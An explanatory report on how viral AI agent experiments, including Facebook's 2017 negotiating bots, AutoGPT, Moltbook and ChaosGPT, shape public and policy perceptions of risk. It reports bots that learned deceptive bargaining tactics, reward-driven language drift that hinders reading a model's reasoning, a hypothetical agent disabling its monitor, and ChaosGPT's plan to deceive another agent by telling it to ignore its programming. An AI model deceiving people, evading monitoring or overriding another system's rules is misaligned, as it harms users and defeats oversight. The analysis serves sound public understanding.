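# How viral AI agent experiments shape public and policy views of AI risk

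## How an agent experiment becomes evidence about risk

A viral agent experiment is a trial of AI agents whose outputs spread widely and which people take as evidence about AI in general. It may be a laboratory's safety test, a company's showcase or a hobbyist's project. Examples include AutoGPT, a 2023 program that had a language model break a goal into steps and work through them, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose stranger posts went viral in 2026. Many people see a piece of such a trial, but few read its logs. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a study of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) judged that Moltbook and the agent program OpenClaw had arguably raised attention to agents, and concern about them, to new levels. How much people should conclude from such a trial depends on details that often don't reach them.

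### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that has a goal and tools and takes a series of actions. A plain chatbot answers a question with text and stops, and the reader decides what happens next. An agent adds what *AI Agent Systems* (2026) calls an execution loop, which is software that runs the model repeatedly.

Suppose a user wants the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday. The software sends the model this goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a payment form. The model responds with a request to open a timetable. The software opens it, adds the result to a record that serves as memory, and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the software reaches a limit. The programmer Simon Willison writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough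 agreed upon definition*). The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also uses the loop to distinguish agents from single model calls and fixed scripts, which do not adapt when something new comes up.

The threshold for agency is less settled. Staufer and colleagues set criteria for their index instead of choosing a definition. An agent had to do most of a task without constant supervision, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and handle vague requests. It could still depend on its user for critical decisions. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is stricter on this point, describing agents as working with "little to no human oversight".

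Agents pose different risks from chatbots mostly because they can do damage themselves. Staufer and colleagues write that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website itself. But agents also produce plain text, and a chatbot could also have written an agent's threatening forum post, however elaborate the software that posted it.

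### From the agent to the official's desk

This example is invented, but each step in it is ordinary. A man sets up an agent on a social network for agents and tells it, in its standing instructions, to play a sardonic robot who is tired of its masters. Over a week it posts four hundred times, mostly about spreadsheets. In one post, it declares that machines should stop waiting for permission.

A screenshot of an agent's post shows the post and its score, but leaves out the owner's instructions, the thread the agent was answering and the 399 other posts. Readers also can't tell from it whether the model wrote the words or the owner typed them in. Attribution means working out whether an output came from the agent acting alone or from a person directing it. This usually requires logs, which a screenshot doesn't include.

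An account with two million followers reposts the image under the words "It has begun", without a link to the original. Its followers see that interpretation before they read the post. A reporter picks up the story, can't reach the owner before the deadline and says so in the ninth paragraph. The editor's headline reads "AI agents call for revolt", although the post came from one agent playing a role. A week later, a legislator's aide preparing a page of background for a hearing adds a line about "recent reports of AI agents plotting against users" and cites the headline, so a misleading account has reached the legislator's office without anyone lying.

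Missing context can also make an agent seem safer than it is. A screenshot of an agent's sardonic post, for example, doesn't show whether the agent had the password to its owner's bank account, which would be a better reason to worry than anything it posted.

Experiments give some support to the idea that messages drift towards alarm. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 study by Moussaid and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew as it went. The study is much better evidence for the direction of the drift than for its size on a social network.

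Officials have reasons to take a report seriously even when it has little evidence behind it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Alarm and official action can also overlap quickly. Columbia Journalism Review's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023) describes a few weeks in spring 2023 in which chatbots invented a harassment scandal about a real professor, more than 20,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, Italy banned ChatGPT, and the Biden administration began to consider regulation. The timing doesn't prove that the scares caused the official steps, and the officials' stated worries about privacy, discrimination and the spread of harmful information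 differed from the letter's fear of systems powerful enough to endanger society.

### Why a small event can cause a large reaction

Researchers were studying this pattern decades before modern chatbots. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public concern and expense. They argue that news of a hazard passes through "stations" (scientists, agencies, the press, campaigners, opinion leaders and friends), each of which strengthens some parts of the message, weakens others and passes on the altered version. Heavy coverage, drama, loaded symbols and open disagreement among experts can all raise alarm. People then act on what they have heard, and the effects spread. For example, when Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at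 first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%.

Filtering can start with the experts who assess a risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide and concentrated on food and groundwater, where public worry was greatest, although it knew leaded gasoline was also a significant source of exposure. By the same logic, a laboratory that writes up its own agent test is already a station that filters information about risk.

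The process that amplifies concern about a danger can also mute it, and Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples. They also thought that public alarm is not always exaggerated and sometimes corrects expert assessments that count deaths but ignore lost trust. They even denied that a "true" risk exists apart from the socially "distorted" one. That is hard to accept in full, because how often agents delete their users' files is a matter of fact, whatever anybody feels about it. The framework explains well how concern spreads, as *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) illustrates, but it does not measure how much concern a hazard deserves.

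The framework's concept of signal value fits agent experiments especially well. An event's signal value is how much it seems to reveal about a wider danger, regardless of the harm it did itself. Kasperson and colleagues took the idea from a 1987 article in *Science* by the psychologist Paul Slovic, one of their co-authors. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor suggests that nobody is fully in control. The radiation released at Three Mile Island in 1979 probably killed no one, yet the accident led to stricter rules, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. Many agent experiments matter almost entirely for their signal value, since they injure nobody and involve a technology that most people don't understand. The signal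 may still be sound, because a near miss in an unfamiliar system can provide real information about its dangers.

Memory also distorts judgment. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words, and 105 of them chose first place for most of the letters. All five are more common in third place, but it is much easier to think of words that start with K. Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that a driver who passes an overturned car will think an accident more likely for a while.

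Ease of recall is a decent guide to how common something is most of the time, because common things are easier to remember. It fails when something is easy to recall because it is dramatic or often repeated, and a viral screenshot is both. But relying on ease of recall can also make people too calm. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study of flood plains by Robert Kates, who found that managers treated the floods they had recently lived through as the worst worth planning for. A vivid demonstration of something that hasn't happened yet might help people in that position.

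None of this guarantees that a government will act. In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the policy agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) presents Thomas Birkland's 1997 definition, under which the event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, threatens a definable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same moment. A harmless demonstration could meet that definition, because the event can reveal possible harm instead of causing it.

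The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is the textbook example of an event that changed policy. It broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly draw attention but often change no law. Birkland uses the term *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. DeLeo and colleagues review research suggesting that a single event seldom makes new policy possible and that experience has to accumulate first. They also warn against treating a new law as proof that anyone learned something, since many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programs.

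### How far a demonstration should move belief

Calibration is the match between how likely people think something is and how often it happens. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events and about 20 of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A public can be well or badly calibrated whether it is frightened or relaxed.

Nobody can score a single forecast about a unique event, such as whether AI agents will one day escape human control. But the likelihood ratio can still be used to judge whether a piece of evidence changed someone's belief by a sensible amount. It measures how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the prior odds of the claim by this ratio.

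The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Say a reader gives a 5% chance to the claim that a certain kind of agent holds hostile goals, and 95% to the alternative that it merely imitates fiction. The reader then sees a hostile post. Suppose an agent with hostile goals would produce such a post with probability 0.95, and an imitator with probability 0.90, science fiction being full of angry robots. The new probability is

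(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.0475 / 0.9025 ≈ 5.3%.

Even if the post is chilling, its likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so it raises the reader's probability estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Now suppose the reader sees something else: the agent, with nothing in its instructions to prompt it, disables the software that monitors it. Let the probabilities be 0.50 for an agent with hostile goals and 0.02 for an imitator. The ratio is 25, and the result is

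(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.025 / 0.044 ≈ 57%.

By these numbers, hostile agents do this less often than they write hostile posts, but it is far better evidence of hostility because imitators hardly ever do it.

The screenshot problem can undo even this. If someone ran the agent a hundred times and published only the most alarming run, the reader would learn only that the behavior happened at least once. That would be practically certain if the agent had hostile goals, but imitation would also produce it with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. The likelihood ratio would drop from 25 to about 1.15, so the reader's 5% estimate that the agent has hostile goals should rise to 5.7%, not 57%. A full count would restore the strength of the evidence, since fifty alarming runs out of a hundred would suggest hostile goals and two would suggest imitation.

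People don't naturally weigh new evidence against prior probability. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people read personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of 5.44, but the answers were essentially the same. A reader makes the same mistake by taking an agent's menacing post as proof of hostile goals without asking how plausible such goals were to begin with.

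An agent that is unlikely to have hostile goals can still be unsafe. If it deletes a company's records while playing a film villain, the company loses those records whatever the motive. So anyone assessing an agent experiment has to ask about more than motive, and four questions cover most of what they need to know.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) relays a caution from the scholars Johnson and Verdicchio that people debating AI risk can mistake human autonomy for the machine's. If a person gave an agent the goal of being menacing, one would expect it to act that way, whatever it is like otherwise.

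Who wrote the output? A post that a person typed or dictated is evidence about that person.

What the agent could do depended on its tools and permissions, and on whether it ran inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. Readers can't tell this from the agent's words alone, because an agent that can only post text may write the same sentence as one that holds a bank password.

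An account of the harm that followed an experiment should state who lost what. It should also separate the damage done by the agent from the losses caused by the reaction, which at Three Mile Island were far larger than those from the accident itself.

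## Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook, now called Meta, published a study of chatbots that haggled over imaginary books, hats and balls. By the end of July, news outlets in several countries were reporting that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented their own language, and some said the engineers had panicked. The researchers had in fact stopped some experiments because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, and these had drifted from usable English.

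### What the researchers built

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) began *Deal or No Deal?* by collecting human negotiations. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 15 cents per conversation to bargain with each other by typed message. Both people in a pair saw the same five to seven objects, but each had a private list of what the objects were worth, 10 points in total. If they failed to agree on a split, both scored zero. The researchers gathered 5,808 dialogues, covering 2,236 combinations of objects and values.

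They then trained a neural network to imitate the dialogues by predicting each next word. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, averaging 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8. So the researchers added reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earns a reward more likely. The model practiced in about 4,000 simulated negotiations, and its reward was the number of points it won. The researchers also had it plan ahead by drafting ten candidates for each message, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sending the one with the best expected score.

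With both additions, the bot beat the imitation model by 8.3 points to 4.2. It also narrowly outscored people, by 4.6 to 4.2, but only 57% of its negotiations with people ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% when people bargained with the imitation model. Many people walked away with nothing rather than give in to a bot that kept rephrasing the same demand. Two people bargaining with each other averaged 6.0 points each, more than either side scored when a person faced the bot.

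Lewis and colleagues also wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. In one example, the hats were worth 5 points each to the bot and the books were worth nothing. The bot first asked for the books and the hats, was refused, then gave up the books and took both hats for a perfect score. The researchers read this as feigned interest in the books. It might just have been a greedy opening bid, though they reported numerous cases like it.

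### Why the wording drifted

After each practice negotiation, the software adjusted the probability of every word the learning model had written. In simplified form, the credit for a word was

0.95^(T − t) × (r − μ),

where r is the model's score, μ is its running average score, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the word's position in it. If a model that usually scored 6 points won 8, the last word would get a credit of 2, and a word twenty places earlier would get about 0.7. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the words are English.

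A bot still benefits from using English if its partner understands nothing else. In some early experiments, however, the researchers updated both models as they talked, so each could adapt to the other's odd habits. A phrase that no person would write could then score as well as a normal English sentence. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), a reprint of an Atlantic article by Adrienne LaFrance, includes a sample in which a bot called Bob writes "i can i i everything else" and Alice answers "balls have zero to me to me to me", with several more repetitions of "to me".

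It isn't clear how much this meant. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the analogy that someone who says "the" five times might mean that they want five copies of an item. News reports turned this into translations. Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* suggested that one of Bob's lines amounted to "I'll have three and you have everything else", while Quartz's *Facebook didn't kill its language-building AI because it was too smart* proposed that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange". The paper doesn't test either reading. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that such conversations sometimes still ended in deals, but two models would also reach deals if they had merely settled into a habit of dividing things the same way.

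Lewis and colleagues made two changes to stop the drift. They froze one of the two models, so that the learner always negotiated with a partner trained on human dialogue. After every four rounds of reinforcement learning, they also trained the learner for one round on the human conversations. Some drift remained. The reinforced model predicted human messages slightly worse than the model trained only to imitate people, though the researchers noted that this could reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English. Few of the people who negotiated with the bots appeared to realize they were talking to machines.

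Other laboratories had seen the same thing. Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, called it a "very general phenomenon" in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). If harmless bargaining programs routinely drift like this, garbled dialogue barely raises the probability that a program is dangerous. It is much better evidence for the narrower claim that models which learn together for a reward can end up communicating in ways people can't read.

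### From a line in the paper to a panicked shutdown

The idea of a new language came from Facebook itself. The paper mentions only "divergence from human language", but the company's June 14 blog post, *Deal or no deal?*, said the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". In a 2017 Language Log post, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, the linguist Mark Liberman described the bots' system as "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident".

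The first reports were mild. *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), published the same day as the blog post, covered what its title describes. By June 16 LaFrance had highlighted what she called "a buried line" in Facebook's report. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) presented the line to poets as good news. On June 19 The Next Web published *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), which qualified the claim with "well, kinda". When LaFrance published the dialogue on June 20, she wrote that many readers of her earlier article had reacted with a nervous sort of wonder.

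On July 14 Fast Company's design site ran a long article under a headline about whether researchers should stop AI from inventing languages that humans can't understand. The article treated the missing incentive to use English as a programming mistake, but it correctly reported the researchers' motive, quoting Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, as saying that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". Two days later, Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* also included the motive, along with the more ominous line "Then they stopped it."

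News coverage then began to give a different motive for the shutdown. A summary of the Digital Journal article, carried by EEJournal (2017) on July 28, said the researchers had shut the system down because "it prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI*, by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traces one route by which the story spread. According to BOOM, the website Inquisitr combined the Fast Company dialogue with references to Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, on July 29. Tech Times picked that up on July 30, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian outlets that covered the story took it from IANS. The Indian site FactorDaily quoted Tech Times as saying that Facebook had acted "because things got out of hand".

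BGR's *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI* went furthest, saying that the company "had no choice but to shut down the system". A British tabloid quoted a robotics professor warning that similar technology in military robots "could be lethal". The timing probably helped the story spread. Elon Musk had told American governors on July 15 that AI threatened human civilization, and ten days later he and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had quarreled publicly about it. Fact-checkers at Snopes thought it was probably no coincidence that Musk's warning and the chatbot story were both among that month's most popular news.

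Corrections began on July 31. Gizmodo compared the coverage to a game of telephone, and Batra called it "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post. The Register and Quartz followed on August 1, though several British newspapers ran alarming stories the same day. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reported that the BBC had also debunked the story by August 2. Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He pointed out that by the headlines' standard, researchers shut down AI whenever they stop a job on a computer.

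Some of the corrections were flawed too. The Register attributed the gibberish to a software bug, but the programs had done what their reward encouraged. Batra also slightly overstated his defense, because the "shut down" claim had some basis. Lewis himself said that "we stopped those experiments". The serious error was in the motive that stories gave Facebook, because saying that the company feared losing control implies that there was something to fear.

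The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) shows how little a correction may change. The article originally opened with the statement that Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences", preserved in a repost by Kirkpatrick (2017). The newspaper later rewrote the opening and added a note explaining that nobody had been afraid of the results, but kept the headline.

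The false motive circulated for about three days before the first corrections, and for much longer after them. Fox News carried Mike Wehner's (2017) BGR article, including its claim that engineers panicked, in a version dated September 26. BGR's page still had no correction in September 2026.

There is no sign that any official acted on the story. Musk asked the governors for regulation about two weeks before the shutdown headlines appeared, so the headlines can't have prompted him. The research also continued, and *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) used the same negotiation dialogues to compare newer training methods.

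The coverage largely overlooked the finding that a bot negotiating in English had learned to lie, which deserved more attention. Quartz suggested that people might worry more about that bot than about the machine-readable language. The bots were only bargaining over a few imaginary hats, but a program that finds misleading tactics because they earn points is a more general problem than one that keeps repeating "to me".

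### The comparison with Moltbook

Batra returned to the episode in February 2026, when some posts on Moltbook proposed private languages or encrypted channels for AI agents. By then he had left Facebook and co-founded Yutori, a company that builds agents. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It feels like I'm seeing that same movie play out over and over again". He thinks people keep attributing intentions to behavior that has a mechanical explanation, and that their reactions reveal more about them than about the bots.

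This is hard to dispute as a description of the headlines. In both years, news sites treated odd text from chatbots as evidence that machines wanted to hide something from people. The first episode may even have contributed to the second. Batra noted that the Moltbook agents' training data must have included coverage of his experiment, so a bot asking for a secret language could be repeating that coverage.

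The Facebook and Moltbook texts had different causes, however. Facebook's bots did drift into wording people couldn't follow, because both models were learning from a reward as they talked. The Moltbook agents ran on language models that weren't learning from their exchanges, and they asked for privacy in plain language. Kahn argues that they were probably imitating science fiction and ordinary internet users, who often ask to move a conversation to private messages. It was also unclear how much people had prompted the Moltbook posts, whereas Facebook's researchers knew their models had produced the garbled lines.

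Kahn also writes that language models learn "only a tiny bit" through reinforcement learning, which understates its role. Developers rely heavily on it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This training has sometimes led models to switch languages midway through their reasoning or invent tokens that people can't interpret. The language drift seen in 2017 therefore still matters to anyone who hopes to supervise an AI model by reading its reasoning, even if it doesn't explain the posts on Moltbook.

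The comparison does not extend to what the agents could do. The 2017 bots produced messages and, at the end, six numbers recording who got which objects. They could not open a file, send an email or spend money, so the worst they could do was make a bad bargain. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, which let them use software on their owners' computers and act across the internet, so even an agent that was only playing a part could do real damage. Batra, though impatient with the headlines, told Kahn that he wouldn't put OpenClaw in its current state on any personal device, and called it "a security nightmare".

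## AutoGPT, 2023

AutoGPT, at first spelled Auto-GPT, was an open-source AI agent. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer who used the name Significant Gravitas, posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub on March 30, 2023 (date from Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT?*). Unlike Facebook's bots, which could only exchange messages about hats and balls, AutoGPT could search the web and write files on its user's computer. Within two weeks, some people were calling it the next big thing in AI and others useless for real work.

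### How the program worked

AutoGPT was a scaffold around an existing AI model, usually GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* defines a scaffold as software that structures the flow of information around a model and leaves the model unchanged.

The user entered one or more goals, and AutoGPT sent them to GPT-4 with a request for a plan and a first action. According to New Atlas' *The insane promise*, each reply contained a paragraph of "thoughts", a reason for them, an updated plan, criticism of the work so far and a proposed next action. The program carried out the action, such as a Google search, stored the result and called GPT-4 again.

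GPT-4 retained nothing between calls, so each request had to include all the information the model needed, within a limited amount of text. According to an early copy of the instructions on GitHub's *Auto-GPT* page, the program could work around this by keeping its records in a database outside the model and loading only the ones that seemed relevant to the current step. It used the older GPT-3.5 to summarize files.

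By default, AutoGPT stopped after every action until the user typed "NEXT COMMAND". Users could remove this check by adding one word to the command that started the program, which switched on continuous mode. The instructions advised against this mode, warning that the AI might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". Users could also approve a fixed number of actions in advance. For high-security tasks, the instructions recommended using a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own.

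The project's GitHub page described AutoGPT as an attempt to make GPT-4 "fully autonomous", but that description was accurate only for the mode its developers told people not to use.

### An ordinary task

In *Auto-GPT*, Corin (2023) logged his third setup of the program, in which he gave it goals about an investment portfolio. In the first loop, GPT-4 wrote that it needed to know the current state of the financial market and would start with a Google search.

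This continuation is invented, but it is based on the kinds of failure that users reported. The search works, and the program stores a summary of the day's share prices, then moves on to bonds and exchange rates. By the twentieth action, the share prices no longer fit in the request, and the database returns the notes on bonds instead. The goal still calls for share prices, and GPT-4 sees no record that they were looked up, so it proposes the same Google search again. Its self-criticism doesn't help much, because it relies on the same incomplete record.

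A user approving each step would probably notice the third identical search. In continuous mode nobody is watching, and every call costs money. If a call costs 15 cents and the program makes one a minute, twenty useful calls cost $3, while a loop that runs overnight for eight hours makes 480 calls and costs $72. The developers reported that a full day of work on AutoGPT could cost $20 in OpenAI fees, and they told users to set spending limits.

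Long tasks were difficult even without loops. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the program can't recover from a failed step, the probability of completing n steps is

pⁿ.

If each step has a 95% chance of success, a five-step task succeeds 77% of the time and a fifty-step task 8% of the time. This model is rough, because real steps aren't independent and agents sometimes recover from errors. But it shows how a program could look impressive in a short demonstration and fail at nearly everything a business would want from it.

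### The reaction in April 2023

AutoGPT attracted attention extremely fast. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, wrote on April 13 that it had collected 44,000 GitHub stars in seven days. GitHub users star projects to bookmark or endorse them. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 161,310 stars on April 25, 2024, so more than a quarter of that total came in those seven days. A later Ecosyste.ms record, *AutoGPT*, lists 178,271 stars about three years after the project began. These figures measure attention but not use, because people can star a project without running it or completing a task with it.

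Much of the enthusiasm was on Twitter. The blog Learning Ecosystems collected posts from April 11 and 12, one of which compared AutoGPT to giving GPT models "a memory and a body". The same post quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as calling it "the next frontier of prompt engineering", the craft of wording instructions for a model. Sully Omar, who posted several demonstrations, wrote on April 7 that "soon you won't even need to code anymore". In one demonstration, which Lifehacker Australia described, Omar pretended to run a shoe company and asked the agent for a report on the company's top five competitors in waterproof shoes. The agent produced the report and noted that some product reviews might be fake.

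That was a useful result, if the report was accurate. Other demonstrations achieved less. New Atlas found people boasting that AutoGPT had built them a whole website when it had made only a contact form on a colored background.

The business press shared the excitement and added some fear. On April 15, Fortune published *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023), about a similar agent program.

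Skeptics focused on whether AutoGPT worked. Xiao argued that its limitations made it unsuitable for real-world use. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reported that many developers agreed, and that the program often got stuck in loops and produced nothing for long periods. The project's own instructions included a warning that it might not do well in complex business settings, along with the request, "if it actually does, please share your results!"

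### What early tests found

Researchers soon tried the same design on standard tasks. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested such agents in two simulations. In WebShop, an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written request, and in ALFWorld it does household chores in a home described in text. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude or Vicuna. Performance improved significantly when the language model also received suggestions from a smaller model that had learned the task from examples. The general model, running in a loop, was evidently choosing some poor actions that a smaller, specialized model could help it avoid.

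*AutoGen* (2023), a paper presenting a rival framework, reports less success with AutoGPT. The researchers tried it on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, and struggled to make it follow the instructions for using the benchmark. They blamed its "limited extensibility" for its trouble with complex rules. They had a competing product to promote, but if they were right, part of the fault lay in the software around GPT-4, and the same model might have done more with a better scaffold.

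The clearest evidence of what agents like AutoGPT could do came from tests of other agents. In August 2023, the research group ARC Evals published trials of four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents struggled with tasks that an office junior could do in a few minutes. According to the UK government's discussion paper, they were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news stories and failed to identify a company's recent hires.

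### AutoGPT in official documents

On July 25, less than four months after AutoGPT's release, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio mentioned it once in written evidence to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). He was explaining how easily a malicious person could give an AI system a harmful goal. He cited AutoGPT to show that it is "fairly easy" to turn a chatbot into a system that acts on the internet without a human in the loop, which he said greatly increases the potential for harm.

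The first half of that claim holds up well. AutoGPT showed that one developer could build such a system around somebody else's model, and its tendency to loop doesn't contradict Bengio, because he didn't say the system was competent. The second half was more a statement about the future, since a criminal using AutoGPT in July 2023 would have run into the same loops as other users. Bengio's recommendations included limiting the ability of highly capable AI systems to act in the world, but none was aimed at AutoGPT in particular.

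In October 2023 the British government published several papers for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The main discussion paper came out the week before the summit, according to the UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The paper, on which Bengio commented as a reviewer, introduces AutoGPT as the "most well-publicised" AI agent and uses it to explain what a scaffold does. It adds that current agents struggle with most tasks, often get stuck in loops and can't correct themselves. Its discussion of whether AI could copy itself and survive online without human help doesn't mention AutoGPT and instead uses controlled tests by ARC Evals as evidence.

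A longer companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, considers whether AutoGPT worked. It repeats a claim that the program had built an app by choosing the software, writing the code and testing it, but warns that the report came from "an unverified blog". Most of the Twitter threads gave no such warning. The paper also cites Xiao's post for other users' complaints about loops, so the evidence on both sides came from online posts. Annex A concludes that more capable agents would probably need "substantial research", including on better planning, a working memory and self-correction.

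The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, doesn't mention AutoGPT, even where it discusses automated hacking. It describes generative AI as "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025, meaning a 25–35% chance on its probability scale. None of the three papers is a statement of government policy, and none contains any sign that AutoGPT prompted a particular measure.

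### Two ways to misread AutoGPT

One mistake was to think that agents already worked. The successes people posted were probably real in many cases, but they were a poor guide to how often AutoGPT succeeded. If 10,000 people each tried one task and AutoGPT managed 5% of them, 500 people would have a success to post, and most of the other 9,500 would have nothing worth posting. A reader who saw those 500 posts could easily conclude that AutoGPT was reliable.

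The opposite mistake was to see AutoGPT fail and conclude that agents would not work for a long time. Xiao and Chatterjee addressed only whether developers should use the program in 2023, and they were right that it wasn't ready. But a reader could easily read their verdict as a forecast, and the failures were weak evidence for one. An early program built around a 2023 model would probably have failed at long tasks whether good agents were three or thirty years away.

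There were also reasons to expect fast improvement. In the rough calculation above, raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate on a fifty-step task from 8% to 61%, and at 99.9% it reaches 95%. A small improvement in the language model can therefore make an unreliable agent useful. Developers could also swap one model for another, as Yang and colleagues showed by running the same design with four different models. The UK discussion paper pointed out that developers could improve prompts, tools and scaffolds cheaply, without training a new model.

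By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they sometimes work in large teams. They still use AutoGPT's basic loop, but with much better models. Governments also have better ways to track agents' progress. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute runs its own tests of autonomy and draws on them in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so officials no longer have to judge agents from blog posts.

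Both mistakes were avoidable at the time. In April 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* described agents like AutoGPT as "still in their infancy", bad at long-term planning and prone to repeating their errors. It still called them a step towards dangerous uses of autonomous AI, because they reduced human oversight. Its main example was ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT that a user had told to destroy humanity.

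## ChaosGPT, 2023

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of AutoGPT that an anonymous user told to destroy humanity. The user posted a YouTube video of the run on April 5, 2023, six days after AutoGPT's release. In about 25 minutes, the program searched Google for weapons, failed to enlist another AI program and wrote menacing posts for Twitter. A week later the video had more than 100,000 views, and news sites were describing an AI that wanted to wipe people out.

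### What the user typed and what the program did

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* explains that AutoGPT started from a name, a character and a list of goals. One user named the agent ChaosGPT, described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", and gave it five goals: destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and become immortal.

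Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) reproduced ChaosGPT's list of goals, which included motives. According to the first goal, the AI sees humanity as a threat to its own survival and to the planet's well-being. According to the third, it enjoys causing chaos. The user also switched on continuous mode, which let the program act without approval, and typed "y" at the confirmation prompt.

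The program's first entry under "thoughts" was that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available. Futurism quotes the program's three-step plan to search Google, write an article about the results, and work the weapons into its long-term strategy. The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The program then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers who liked destructive weapons.

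ChaosGPT passed some of its research to a second AI agent running on GPT-3.5. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, published on April 7, the second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT produced a plan to deceive the agent and told it to ignore its programming. That didn't work, so ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

Two tweets appeared on April 5. One asked what would happen if ChaosGPT got hold of a Tsar Bomba, and the other called human beings destructive and selfish and said they had to be eliminated. It isn't clear how the text reached Twitter. Futurism lists tools for browsing the web, reading and writing files, contacting other GPT agents and running code, but none for posting tweets. The program may have posted them by running code, or the user may have pasted them in.

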